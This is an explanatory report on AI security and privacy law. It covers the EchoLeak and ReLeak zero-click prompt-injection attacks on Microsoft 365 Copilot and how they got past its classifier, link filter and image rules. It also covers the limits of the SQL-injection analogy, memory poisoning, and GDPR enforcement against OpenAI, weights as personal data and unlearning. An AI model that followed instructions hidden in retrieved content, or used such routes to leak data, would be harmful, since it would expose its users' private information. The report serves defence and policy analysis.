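When an employee asks Copilot a question, software searches the company's emails, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, known as its context. Anyone can send an email, so a stranger's words can end up in the same context as an internal budget. In the EchoLeak attack, the stranger's email contained instructions that the model followed, and its answer carried private data out of the company. The employee had to ask Copilot a question that led the software to retrieve the email, but did not have to open it.

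The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context at that moment. *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page by Aim Labs, which found the flaw, lists the chat history, documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as user names. The leaked data would therefore have depended partly on what the employee was asking about.

Microsoft already had safeguards against this. A classifier looked for prompt injection in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the classifier missed the email because it read like instructions to the human recipient. The filter failed because it did not recognise every way of writing a link, and the browser rule failed because a service on the approved list could pass data to an outside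 server.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes changes that strip certain links and images from outside content, and says Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Those options may explain a contradiction in Aim Labs' accounts. Ravia says that no setting could have prevented the attack, while the question-and-answer page says organisations can tell Copilot to ignore outside email.

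Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of it. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and the attack could keep Copilot from mentioning the email in its answer.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to take data from an AI product in general use. But the programmer Simon Willison says, in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, that a dozen products had already had similar leaks. The more defensible claim is that EchoLeak was the first such leak in a widely used product to need no particular action from the victim.

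### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases had a similar problem for years, called SQL injection. Suppose a hospital's website has a box for a patient's surname, and the program pastes the visitor's text directly into a command written in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. A visitor who types a quotation mark in the right place can end the surname early. The database then treats the rest of the text as part of the command, so the visitor could request every patient's records.

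A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database fixes the command's structure without using the surname, then only compares the surname with those it has stored. If a visitor types a command, the database searches for a patient with that text as a surname and finds no match, so it doesn't need to detect whether the text is malicious.

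Language models have no equivalent, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. The operator's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. Developers can label the email as data or train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions. These measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but they can't guarantee that it won't.

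David C, a technical director at the NCSC, prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker doesn't have. In EchoLeak, the stranger exploited Copilot's access to the company's files. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does, and that an organisation unable to accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use one.

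The argument does not prove that training can never make such failures extremely rare. But rare failures matter when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious emails, and an attacker sends 100 that differ enough for the filter's mistakes to be independent. The probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Against a properly parameterised query, the hundredth attempt has no more chance than the first.

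SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. David C attributes the improvement to safer defaults that followed a decade of break-ins. He worries that companies are repeating the early part of this history by adding language models to most of their applications. Unlike SQL injection, prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

### NIST's proposal to screen for commands

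A month later, NIST used the same comparison more favourably in a draft outline of an overlay, which is a selection of existing security controls with guidance for adapting them to one kind of system. For control SI-03(08), which covers detecting unauthorised commands, NIST (2026) proposes checking incoming data for system-level commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified".

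The outline covers only predictive AI, and NIST plans to cover generative AI in a later volume. One of the outline's two examples is a model that uses sensor readings to predict when equipment will fail. The comparison works well for this model, because software can reject any reading that is not a number within a plausible range.

The other example is a predictive model that scores job applicants' CVs. A CV is free text, but a model that can only produce a score cannot carry out a command. Screening could still catch text aimed at the database or operating system behind the model. It would miss a CV stuffed with flattering keywords, although that is a different kind of attack.

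David C also uses CVs as an example, but with a language model scoring them. An applicant hides a line telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may follow the instruction. The line contains no special symbols or database commands, and it could be worded in so many ways that a list of forbidden phrases would catch only the most obvious attempts. An employer that replaced its predictive model with a language model could therefore lose much of its protection even if it kept the same screening software.

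Parameterised queries were a better defence against SQL injection than detection because they made it unnecessary to recognise an attack. NIST's proposal therefore borrows the weaker of the two database defences. Detecting failed attacks is still worthwhile because, as NIST points out, attackers can learn from a failed command and try again. David C recommends watching for failed attempts to use an AI system's tools for the same reason.

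### What ordinary security can fix

Reddy and Gujral matched the stages of EchoLeak to controls in SP 800-53, NIST's existing catalogue. The catalogue has a relevant control for each stage, but some would help much more than others:

| What went wrong | Existing controls | How much they help |
|---|---|---|
| The filter missed the instructions in the email | Input validation, spam protection | Catch some attacks, but new wording can get past them |
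| Copilot combined a stranger's email with internal files | Least privilege | Limits what can leak |
| The answer carried data to an outside server | Information flow enforcement, boundary protection | Can completely block a known route |
| Copilot's answer did not mention the email | Audit records | Help investigators after a leak |

Microsoft (2025) makes a similar distinction between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Its Spotlighting technique is probabilistic. It marks outside text with delimiters, puts a special character between the words, or encodes the whole text, and instructs the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. Blocking untrusted links and images is deterministic, because ordinary code can remove them from an answer regardless of what the model was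 told to write. A complete block would have stopped EchoLeak even though the model followed the email's instructions.

The guarantee covers only the routes that developers have thought of. An assistant that can post to a public website can leak data there. Microsoft notes that even an assistant's decision whether to use a tool could reveal one bit of information if the attacker can see the result.

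Least privilege is hard to apply to an assistant like Copilot. It had the same access as the employee it was helping, so it had no excess permissions in the usual sense, but a stranger's email could make use of that access. Companies can reduce the damage by keeping their most sensitive files away from the assistant. David C also recommends a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever supplied the text it is processing. A hospital's chatbot would then lose access to patient records as soon as it read an outside referral letter, which is often when a doctor would want it to compare the two.

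One way around this is to split the work between two models. The first, with no access to records, could read the letter and fill in a form whose fields accept only a date, a department or a drug from a fixed list. Ordinary code would then pass the form to a second model that can see the patient's records. A hidden line in the letter might still cause the first model to enter the wrong drug, but an instruction to send the records elsewhere could not reach the second model, because no field would accept it. This restores something like the boundary in a parameterised query, but anything in the letter that does not fit the form is lost.

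Microsoft lists research on similar deterministic designs, including FIDES, which tracks where an agent's data came from and uses this to restrict what the agent can do. David C likewise advises developers to focus more on limiting what a system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model. Neither approach enables the model to tell instructions from data reliably.

Limits on access would not stop instructions in a referral letter from making a chatbot leave an allergy out of its summary, just as they would not stop a poisoned chatbot from giving a wrong dose. An analytics database could store the same letter for years without its wording affecting any other record. The most practical safeguard for the chatbot is probably to have a doctor read the original letter, but that removes much of the reason for having a summary.

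### Newer attacks and AI agents

After the EchoLeak fix, the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, found three more ways to make Copilot leak data through an unopened email. It disclosed them on 3 December 2026 and named them ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November.

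One of Microsoft's documented protections was supposed to stop code in an isolated environment from sending data out, but it failed. Even a deterministic defence works only if it is implemented correctly. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers complain that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They sell protection for AI systems, so they benefit from saying so, but they also found three working attacks.

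The effects of an injection can outlast the conversation. The security company Varonis found a different flaw, which let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* explains that changing the password would not help, because the instructions were stored with the user's own account. Deleting the stored text should fix the problem.

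The software company Atlassian had a similar problem with its AI assistant, Rovo. A single crafted link could make Rovo send out company data, according to *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026). Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

AI agents can do more harm because they can act as well as answer. An agent that can send email might send a fraudulent link to the user's colleagues, and the message would pass the usual checks for forged senders because it came from the user's account. An agent that can run commands might run ones supplied by an attacker. Asking the user to approve each risky action can prevent this. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to send it. The protection weakens if an agent asks so often that people stop reading the requests.

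Researchers demonstrated the ReLeak attacks, and Cato AI Labs knows of no real attacks that used it, although the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, uses the word "campaign". However, Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing prompt injection tools to use against agents.

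### Numbering, scoring and patching

Software companies and researchers have a well-established way of handling security flaws. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the flaw gets a public number in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Other systems score its severity from 0 to 10 and classify the type of mistake that caused it. Administrators can then look up the number, check whether they have an affected version and install the update.

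EchoLeak went through all these steps. Its public record, CVE-2025-32711, reproduced by GCVE (2025), contains two severity scores. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, rated it 7.5 (high). Both agreed that the attack was easy, worked remotely and required nothing from the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the flaw let an attacker cross from one security zone into another, which raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and slightly compromise the integrity of data, which raises it to 9.3.

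They might differ over the first point because the stranger's text reached data it should not have been able to reach, but Copilot read only files it had permission to read.

Other parts of the record also suit EchoLeak poorly. It classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise "special elements", a broad category that includes SQL injection. Quotation marks can be special elements in a database command, but the instructions in the EchoLeak email could be ordinary office English. The affected-version field contains only a dash, because customers use whatever version Microsoft is running. An automated forecast in the record, dated November 2026, gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of exploitation, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had fixed the service some 18 months earlier and no customer could still be running the old version.

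The position paper *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues) argues that applying the existing system to AI is "doomed to fail". Outsiders can usually inspect the flawed part of ordinary software, but AI companies often keep their models and data secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce a flaw or confirm that it is gone. Many attacks on AI also work against a whole class of models, whereas a CVE number normally refers to a flaw in a particular product.

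EchoLeak suggests that "doomed" is too strong. Microsoft could reproduce the attack on its own service, and the leak relied partly on conventional web flaws with clear fixes. The usual process closed those routes despite the secrecy. The second objection is more persuasive. Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Ravia, but the record lists only Microsoft's product. Microsoft could stop data from leaving Copilot by these routes, but the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email would remain in any other product built on it. No single company's patch can fix that, and it is unclear who should be responsible for it.

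Companies also have to decide which prompt injections count as vulnerabilities. Microsoft counts them only if they affect security, for example by leaking data or causing an action the user didn't intend. The security company TecnetOne says Microsoft rejected four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell, including one about revealing its hidden instructions. A threshold is sensible, since a vulnerability catalogue that listed every sentence that can mislead a model would be useless. But a weakness below the threshold may get no public record, even if it later becomes part of a serious attack.

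It is also difficult to decide how long to give companies to fix a flaw before publishing it. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and about eight to fix the flaws that Varonis reported. Both took longer than the 90 days that the researchers who extracted text from chatbots gave the companies. Publishing early would expose customers who cannot install a fix themselves, but long delays leave them unaware of the risk.

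Specialised databases do not yet fill the gap. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found only 40 vulnerabilities in the public AI Vulnerability Database, none dated after 2023. The AI Incident Database is larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but it covers harms of all kinds, including car crashes and wrongful arrests, and a record of who was harmed does not identify the weakness an attacker used.

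Bieringer and colleagues want an independent body to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, after a national strategy to deter attacks on AI and ahead of rules for what agents may access. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, though these companies mainly sell testing and monitoring rather than incident databases.

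## Personal data in training: OpenAI and the Italian regulator

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also reveal the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. This was an ordinary leak of stored records, and OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. But the news prompted Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) to investigate whether OpenAI had been entitled to train its models on people's data. Training on data without a legal right to it involves no attacker, so passwords and filters don't prevent it. The main protection is the law, in this case the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

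### From suspension to fine

On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to stop processing data about people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which ended the investigation, lists the nine conditions the regulator had set for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it trained its models on the data of users and non-users, and give both groups a way to object. If ChatGPT produced false statements about someone, OpenAI had to correct them or, if that was technically impossible, erase the person's data. It also had to check users' ages and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

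ChatGPT returned about a month later with a new privacy notice, forms for objecting and requesting erasure, and an age check. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements, though people could request corrections.

The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine. It also ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers to teach people how to object to the use of their data for training. The Garante took OpenAI's cooperation into account when setting the fine (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *ChatGPT, il Garante privacy chiude l'istruttoria*, 2024). The table compares the GDPR's requirements with the regulator's findings, as described by Chiara in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (2025).

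| Duty | What the GDPR requires | What the Garante decided |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The organisation must have one of six permitted grounds for using the data | OpenAI could not show that it had chosen one before launching ChatGPT |
| Transparency | People must be able to find out who uses their data and why | The privacy notice was only in English and did not properly explain training |
| Accuracy | Personal data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date | The problem was still continuing, so the Irish regulator should handle it |
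| Purpose limitation | Data collected for one purpose may not serve an incompatible one | No breach found |
| Breach notification | The organisation must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours | OpenAI told only the Irish regulator about the March 2023 bug |

The regulator also faulted OpenAI for having no age check and for running a media campaign without agreeing its contents first.

The Garante fined OpenAI for failing to show that it had settled in time on a legal ground for training on people's data. OpenAI said it relied on "legitimate interests", which allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The Garante left it to the Irish regulator to decide whether this ground was good enough, so the fine did not establish that the training was illegal.

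The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, later explained how to decide that question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). First, the developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, and building a chatbot to help users may qualify. Second, the developer must show that it needs the personal data and has no less intrusive way to achieve its goal. Third, people's rights and interests must not outweigh the developer's, which depends partly on what people could reasonably expect when they shared the data. For example, someone who described an illness on a support forum in 2012 could hardly have expected the post to be used to train a chatbot.

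Transparency matters because people can object to the training only if they know about it. According to Chiara, OpenAI stated in its notice that it used chats to improve its service, which the Garante considered too vague for something as new as training a generative model. People who had never used ChatGPT had no reason to read the notice, even though 99% of the pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl.

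Accuracy is harder to achieve in a model than in a database. A chatbot that states the wrong birth date for someone may be combining patterns from millions of texts, and there is no field to correct. The Garante wanted OpenAI to warn users that well-written answers could be wrong. Such a warning may make readers more cautious, but the chatbot can still repeat the error.

The fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, which implies a turnover of about €950 million. The GDPR's maximum of 4% for serious breaches would have been about €38 million. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period. But the limit is based on worldwide turnover because a fine based on one country's sales would barely affect a large company.

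### Why the court annulled the fine

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because it came from the wrong regulator. The judge did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so the ruling neither confirms nor rejects the findings about training.

Under the EU's one-stop shop system, a company based in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT. The Garante, Italy's regulator, began formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, and 20 days later the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante referred the ongoing breaches to the Irish regulator and kept those it considered finished.

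The court held that the whole case should have moved, because the Garante had not yet made its final decision. It relied on an earlier EDPB opinion about companies that set up a base during an investigation. The Garante argued that this opinion covered only continuing breaches, but the court took the word "mainly" in the text to mean that it could also cover finished ones. The court added that if a regulator's authority depended on whether a breach had ended, judges would have to examine the breach before knowing whether the regulator could act.

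That second argument has some force, but the result may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. The commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that the court never showed how Ireland could gain authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. It points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which a dozen European regulators are investigating separately because it has no EU base. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by opening an EU office just before the first fine. It is unsettled whether Ireland could then take them over, and the commentary suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

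As of March 2026, the Garante could still appeal, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). No other European regulator had by then issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. Orders and negotiations had achieved more than fines. The 2023 suspension led to changes in ChatGPT within weeks. After talks with the Irish regulator, Meta delayed training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year, then resumed with better notices and ways to object. X agreed to stop using EU users' posts to train its chatbot, Grok, after the same regulator took it to court. These agreements protected people sooner than a fine would have, but they left few precedents for other companies to follow.

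### Cambridge Analytica and the same principles

The GDPR's principles also explain what was wrong in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the best-known of the big data era. In 2014 the academic Aleksandr Kogan offered Facebook users a personality quiz app. Roughly 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook's rules at the time let it collect data about their friends too. Facebook later estimated that the app might have collected data about 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which used it to build profiles of American voters.

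This was a clear breach of purpose limitation, because people had supplied the data to socialise or take a quiz and the consultancy used it for political campaigns. The friends had not agreed to this or known about it. Only 57 people in Italy had installed the app, but it collected data on 214,077 other users there. The Garante fined Facebook €1 million in 2019 under the law that preceded the GDPR.

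Cambridge Analytica wanted to profile particular people, whereas OpenAI collected personal details incidentally while gathering text to teach its models language. Most people in ChatGPT's training data therefore faced less direct harm. However, Facebook could tell which accounts the app had reached, and in principle someone could find and delete the profiles. Deletion was already difficult to confirm in 2015, when Facebook asked for the data to be destroyed and accepted assurances that it had been. With a trained model, it is also unclear whether any personal data remains to be deleted.

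### Do the weights contain personal data?

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. A model breaks a name into tokens and learns numerical relationships between them, so its weights contain no record of a person that anyone could look up. Attacks may recover some training text, but the authority thought this could take disproportionate effort. In its view, people could still demand to access personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs or have it erased, but had no such rights over the model itself. It also argued that another organisation could lawfully use a model even if the developer had trained it unlawfully.

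That December, the EDPB disagreed, saying that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of getting anyone's data out of it is insignificant, whether by examining the weights or by sending queries. It said regulators should consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost and the available technology. Some models cannot qualify as anonymous, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

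The EDPB has the better argument. Hamburg is right that names can't be read directly in a model's weights, but the same is true of a compressed file until a program unpacks it. The $200 attack on ChatGPT recovered real phone numbers and email addresses, so extraction can be cheap. The attack doesn't show that every model leaks, which is a good reason to decide case by case.

The EDPB's test is strict because the risk must be insignificant for any person in the data. A hospital's model would fail if it reliably reproduced one letter, even if it rarely reproduced others. Withstanding tests against current attacks is not enough either, because the EDPB says such tests are evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Differential privacy during training and limits on who can use the model would help. The same weights might therefore count as anonymous while only hospital staff can access them,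 but as personal data once the hospital publishes them.

The developer has to document its case that a model is anonymous, and a regulator that is unconvinced can treat poor documentation as a breach in itself. According to DLA Piper (2026), France's regulator goes further and considers a re-identification risk analysis compulsory for any model trained on personal data, whatever the likely result.

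EDPB opinions do not bind courts, though the Tribunale di Roma treated the earlier one as an authoritative guide. A national court could still adopt Hamburg's position.

### The ruling on memorised lyrics

A German court has already decided a similar question in copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users were responsible for the answers to their prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It held that the memorised lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, which made the model a copy. EU copyright law lets developers copy works to analyse them, but the court said this exception did not cover copies that remained in the model.

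The ruling was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. A week earlier, an English judge had reached a different conclusion in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because it did not store them. Getty later got permission to appeal on this point. The two rulings concern different laws and different kinds of model, so both could be right.

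The Munich case concerned copyright, which protects the wording of a song, so it does not settle what counts as personal data. Data protection law covers information about a person in any wording. But a court that accepts that a model's weights contain lyrics would struggle to explain why they do not also contain a phone number the model can reproduce. However, a model is much less likely to reproduce most personal details than the lyrics of a famous song.

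### What follows for erasure, security and breaches

Suppose the hospital trains a language model on patients' letters. Its legal duties depend partly on who is right about the weights:

| Situation | If the weights contain personal data | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A patient asks for erasure | The request may extend to the model | The request covers stored letters, chats and outputs |
| The hospital plans its security | It must protect the weights as personal data | It must protect the letters and stored chats |
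| A thief copies only the weights | This may be a breach that the hospital must report | This is a loss of valuable property, but not of personal data |
| The chatbot recites a patient's letter | The answer contains personal data | The answer contains personal data |

The right to erasure has exceptions, and hospitals often have to keep medical records by law. But that would not necessarily entitle a hospital to keep a patient's details in a model it sells to clinics.

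The EDPB says regulators may order a developer that has used data unlawfully to erase that data from its dataset. If that is impossible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate. A clinic that buys a hospital's model may also have to check where the training data came from, and could not plausibly claim ignorance if a court had already ruled against the hospital.

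If a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully but then makes the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's use. The developer could still be fined for the training, but it could keep the model. This is reasonable if the law's only aim is to protect the people in the data, but it does little to discourage other developers from training unlawfully.

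Breach notification was the most conventional part of the Italian case. Chiara reports that the bug affected 440 users in Italy, whom OpenAI notified by email. OpenAI told the Irish regulator within 72 hours and expected it to inform the other regulators. The Garante replied that a company with no EU base must notify the regulator of every country where the breach affected people.

The GDPR's breach-notification rules work poorly for extraction attacks. The 72-hour deadline starts when the organisation becomes aware of a breach, but the hospital may never notice an extraction attack or learn whose letters were exposed. The GDPR allows a public announcement where contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, but that would leave every patient wondering whether their own letter was exposed.

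### Machine unlearning

Erasure requests may extend to a model's weights. Retraining a large language model for every request would be too expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to remove the data's influence.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing the training data into separate parts and training a small model on each. The system combines the small models' answers. To remove a patient, the hospital retrains only the model that saw that patient's record. With 20 equal parts, that is a twentieth of the work. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because they fall in different parts. If k requests are spread at random over S parts, the expected share of the parts that need retraining is

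1 − (1 − 1/S)^k.

For 20 requests and 20 parts, this is about 64%, so handling the requests together saves only about a third of the work. Each small model also learns from less data, which can make the whole system less accurate.

For large language models, researchers usually adjust the finished weights instead. One simple method reverses training by changing the weights to make a text less probable:

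θ_new = θ + η∇L(θ).

L is the loss on the text to be removed from the model, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. The model retains the text if the steps are too small, but if they are too large the model also loses grammar, medical knowledge or facts about other patients, because the same weights serve many purposes.

To test such methods fairly, researchers need to know how a model would behave if it had never seen the data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this comparison possible in *TOFU* by inventing 200 authors and training models on questions and answers about their lives. They then tried to make the models forget some of these authors, and compared the results with models that had never been trained on those authors. None of the methods came close enough to count as effective forgetting.

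In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result using news articles and Harry Potter books. Most of the eight methods they tested stopped the model from reproducing text word for word. But all except one still allowed serious privacy leaks, because someone could tell from the model's behaviour which texts had been in the original data. The methods also reduced the model's general ability and worked poorly when applied to a series of requests.

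Forgotten text can even come back by accident. Companies often round a model's weights to save memory, a process called quantisation. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average, but 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits. These methods change the weights so little that rounding can erase many of the changes.

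Unlearning may still be useful. If a model outputs a patient's phone number, making the number very unlikely to appear again protects the patient from casual users. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report such cases and then test unlearning techniques on the reported data. But it would be wrong for the hospital to tell the patient that it had erased the number, because someone with the model's weights might be able to recover it.

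### Orders to delete the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided this problem by ordering companies to delete whole models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the Facebook data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. The company had already collapsed, so the order mattered mainly as a precedent.

The FTC used the same remedy in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo storage company. Everalbum had used customers' photographs to develop face recognition technology, and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts even though it had promised to delete them. It agreed to delete those photographs and the models it had built with users' images. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete models built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

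Deleting the model takes away the benefit of breaking the rules, which a fine may not do if the product is worth more. It also removes any doubt about whether unlearning worked. But the remedy becomes harder to justify as models grow. These companies had built fairly specialised tools, whereas deleting a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, because a small share of its training data was unlawful, would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. A European regulator would have to weigh those effects and consider retraining as an alternative. A deletion order also cannot retrieve weights that other people have already downloaded.

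### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Personal data can be misused without being used for training. Character.AI, a companion service that lets people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

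Bankrupt companies have tried to sell customer data since the early days of online shopping. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failed toy shop that had offered its customer list for sale after promising never to share it. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The sale of Character.AI raises a similar question, because people gave their information to one company on certain terms and the buyer may want to use it differently.

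The chats can do more damage than a list of toys. The list might reveal a child's age, but months of conversation with an imaginary partner might reveal a user's sexuality, illnesses and thoughts of suicide. The user may also have mentioned relatives who never gave consent. If a buyer trained a new model on the chats, the model might memorise them. Purpose limitation could restrict such training on Europeans' data, but only if regulators enforced it.

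The Garante had already fined the company €158,000 in July 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The regulator found an inadequate privacy notice, weak protection for minors, and delays in assessing privacy risks and appointing an EU representative. The delay in assessing risks matters because a company that does this early is more likely to ask whether it should keep years of intimate chats.

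### Japan, India and the proposed changes to the GDPR

Japan does not generally require organisations to have a legal basis for each use of ordinary personal data. An organisation must specify its purpose and either tell people or publish it, and it usually needs consent to collect sensitive data, such as medical history, or to pass personal data to others. In June 2023 Japan's regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without consent and told it to explain its purposes in Japanese. Under the regulator's guidance, a trained model's weights are not personal information as long as nobody can link them to a particular person. This raises the same difficulty as in Europe, because extracting data from the model can sometimes restore the link.

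India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 relies mainly on consent and has no equivalent of the broad "legitimate interests" ground. But it excludes data that people have made public themselves, so a developer could collect much of the web without asking for consent. The Act is stricter about breaches, since organisations must tell every affected person, however small the risk. Under rules published in November 2025, most of these duties were due to begin in May 2027.

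In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of the GDPR, in a separate bill from the one that amended the AI Act. The bill would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI, provided that people have an unconditional right to object. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if somebody else could. A clinic that could not attack the hospital's model might then fall outside the GDPR, whereas under the EDPB's test, what other people could do with the weights counts.

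The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments. European data protection regulators urged them in early 2026 not to adopt the new definition. Another part of the bill would require organisations to report a breach to the regulator only if it posed a high risk to people, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72. Organisations might then not report a bug that showed strangers a few chat titles, like the one whose press coverage started the Italian investigation.

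## The NIST frameworks and their adaptation to AI

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, covers many kinds of harm from AI, including unfair decisions and physical danger as well as security failures. It has four functions: Govern (assign responsibility), Map (work out what the system is for and whom it could harm), Measure (test it) and Manage (act on the results). In Appendix B, NIST compared the risks of AI with those of ordinary software and said existing frameworks could not comprehensively address attacks on machine learning. Its examples included membership inference, evasion (changing an input slightly so that the model misjudges it) and model extraction (copying a model by sending it queries).

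The word "comprehensively" implies that older guidance may cover part of the problem. NIST has since worked on that assumption, adapting its general security documents to AI one at a time instead of writing a separate set of security rules. This lets an organisation run one security programme for everything it owns, but it has to wait for each adaptation, and most are still drafts.

### Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and the Cyber AI Profile

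The Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of results that a security programme should achieve. NIST first published it in 2014 and released version 2.0 in 2024. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists its six functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A hospital following them would decide who is responsible for security, list its systems and data, protect them, watch for attacks, deal with any that happen and restore normal service.

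The functions break down into 106 specific outcomes. One of them, PR.DS-01 under Protect, applies directly to training data: "The confidentiality, integrity, and availability of data-at-rest are protected." Data at rest means stored data. The hospital could meet this outcome by encrypting its training records, limiting who can change them and keeping backups. These measures would help against a thief or an intruder who edits the records.

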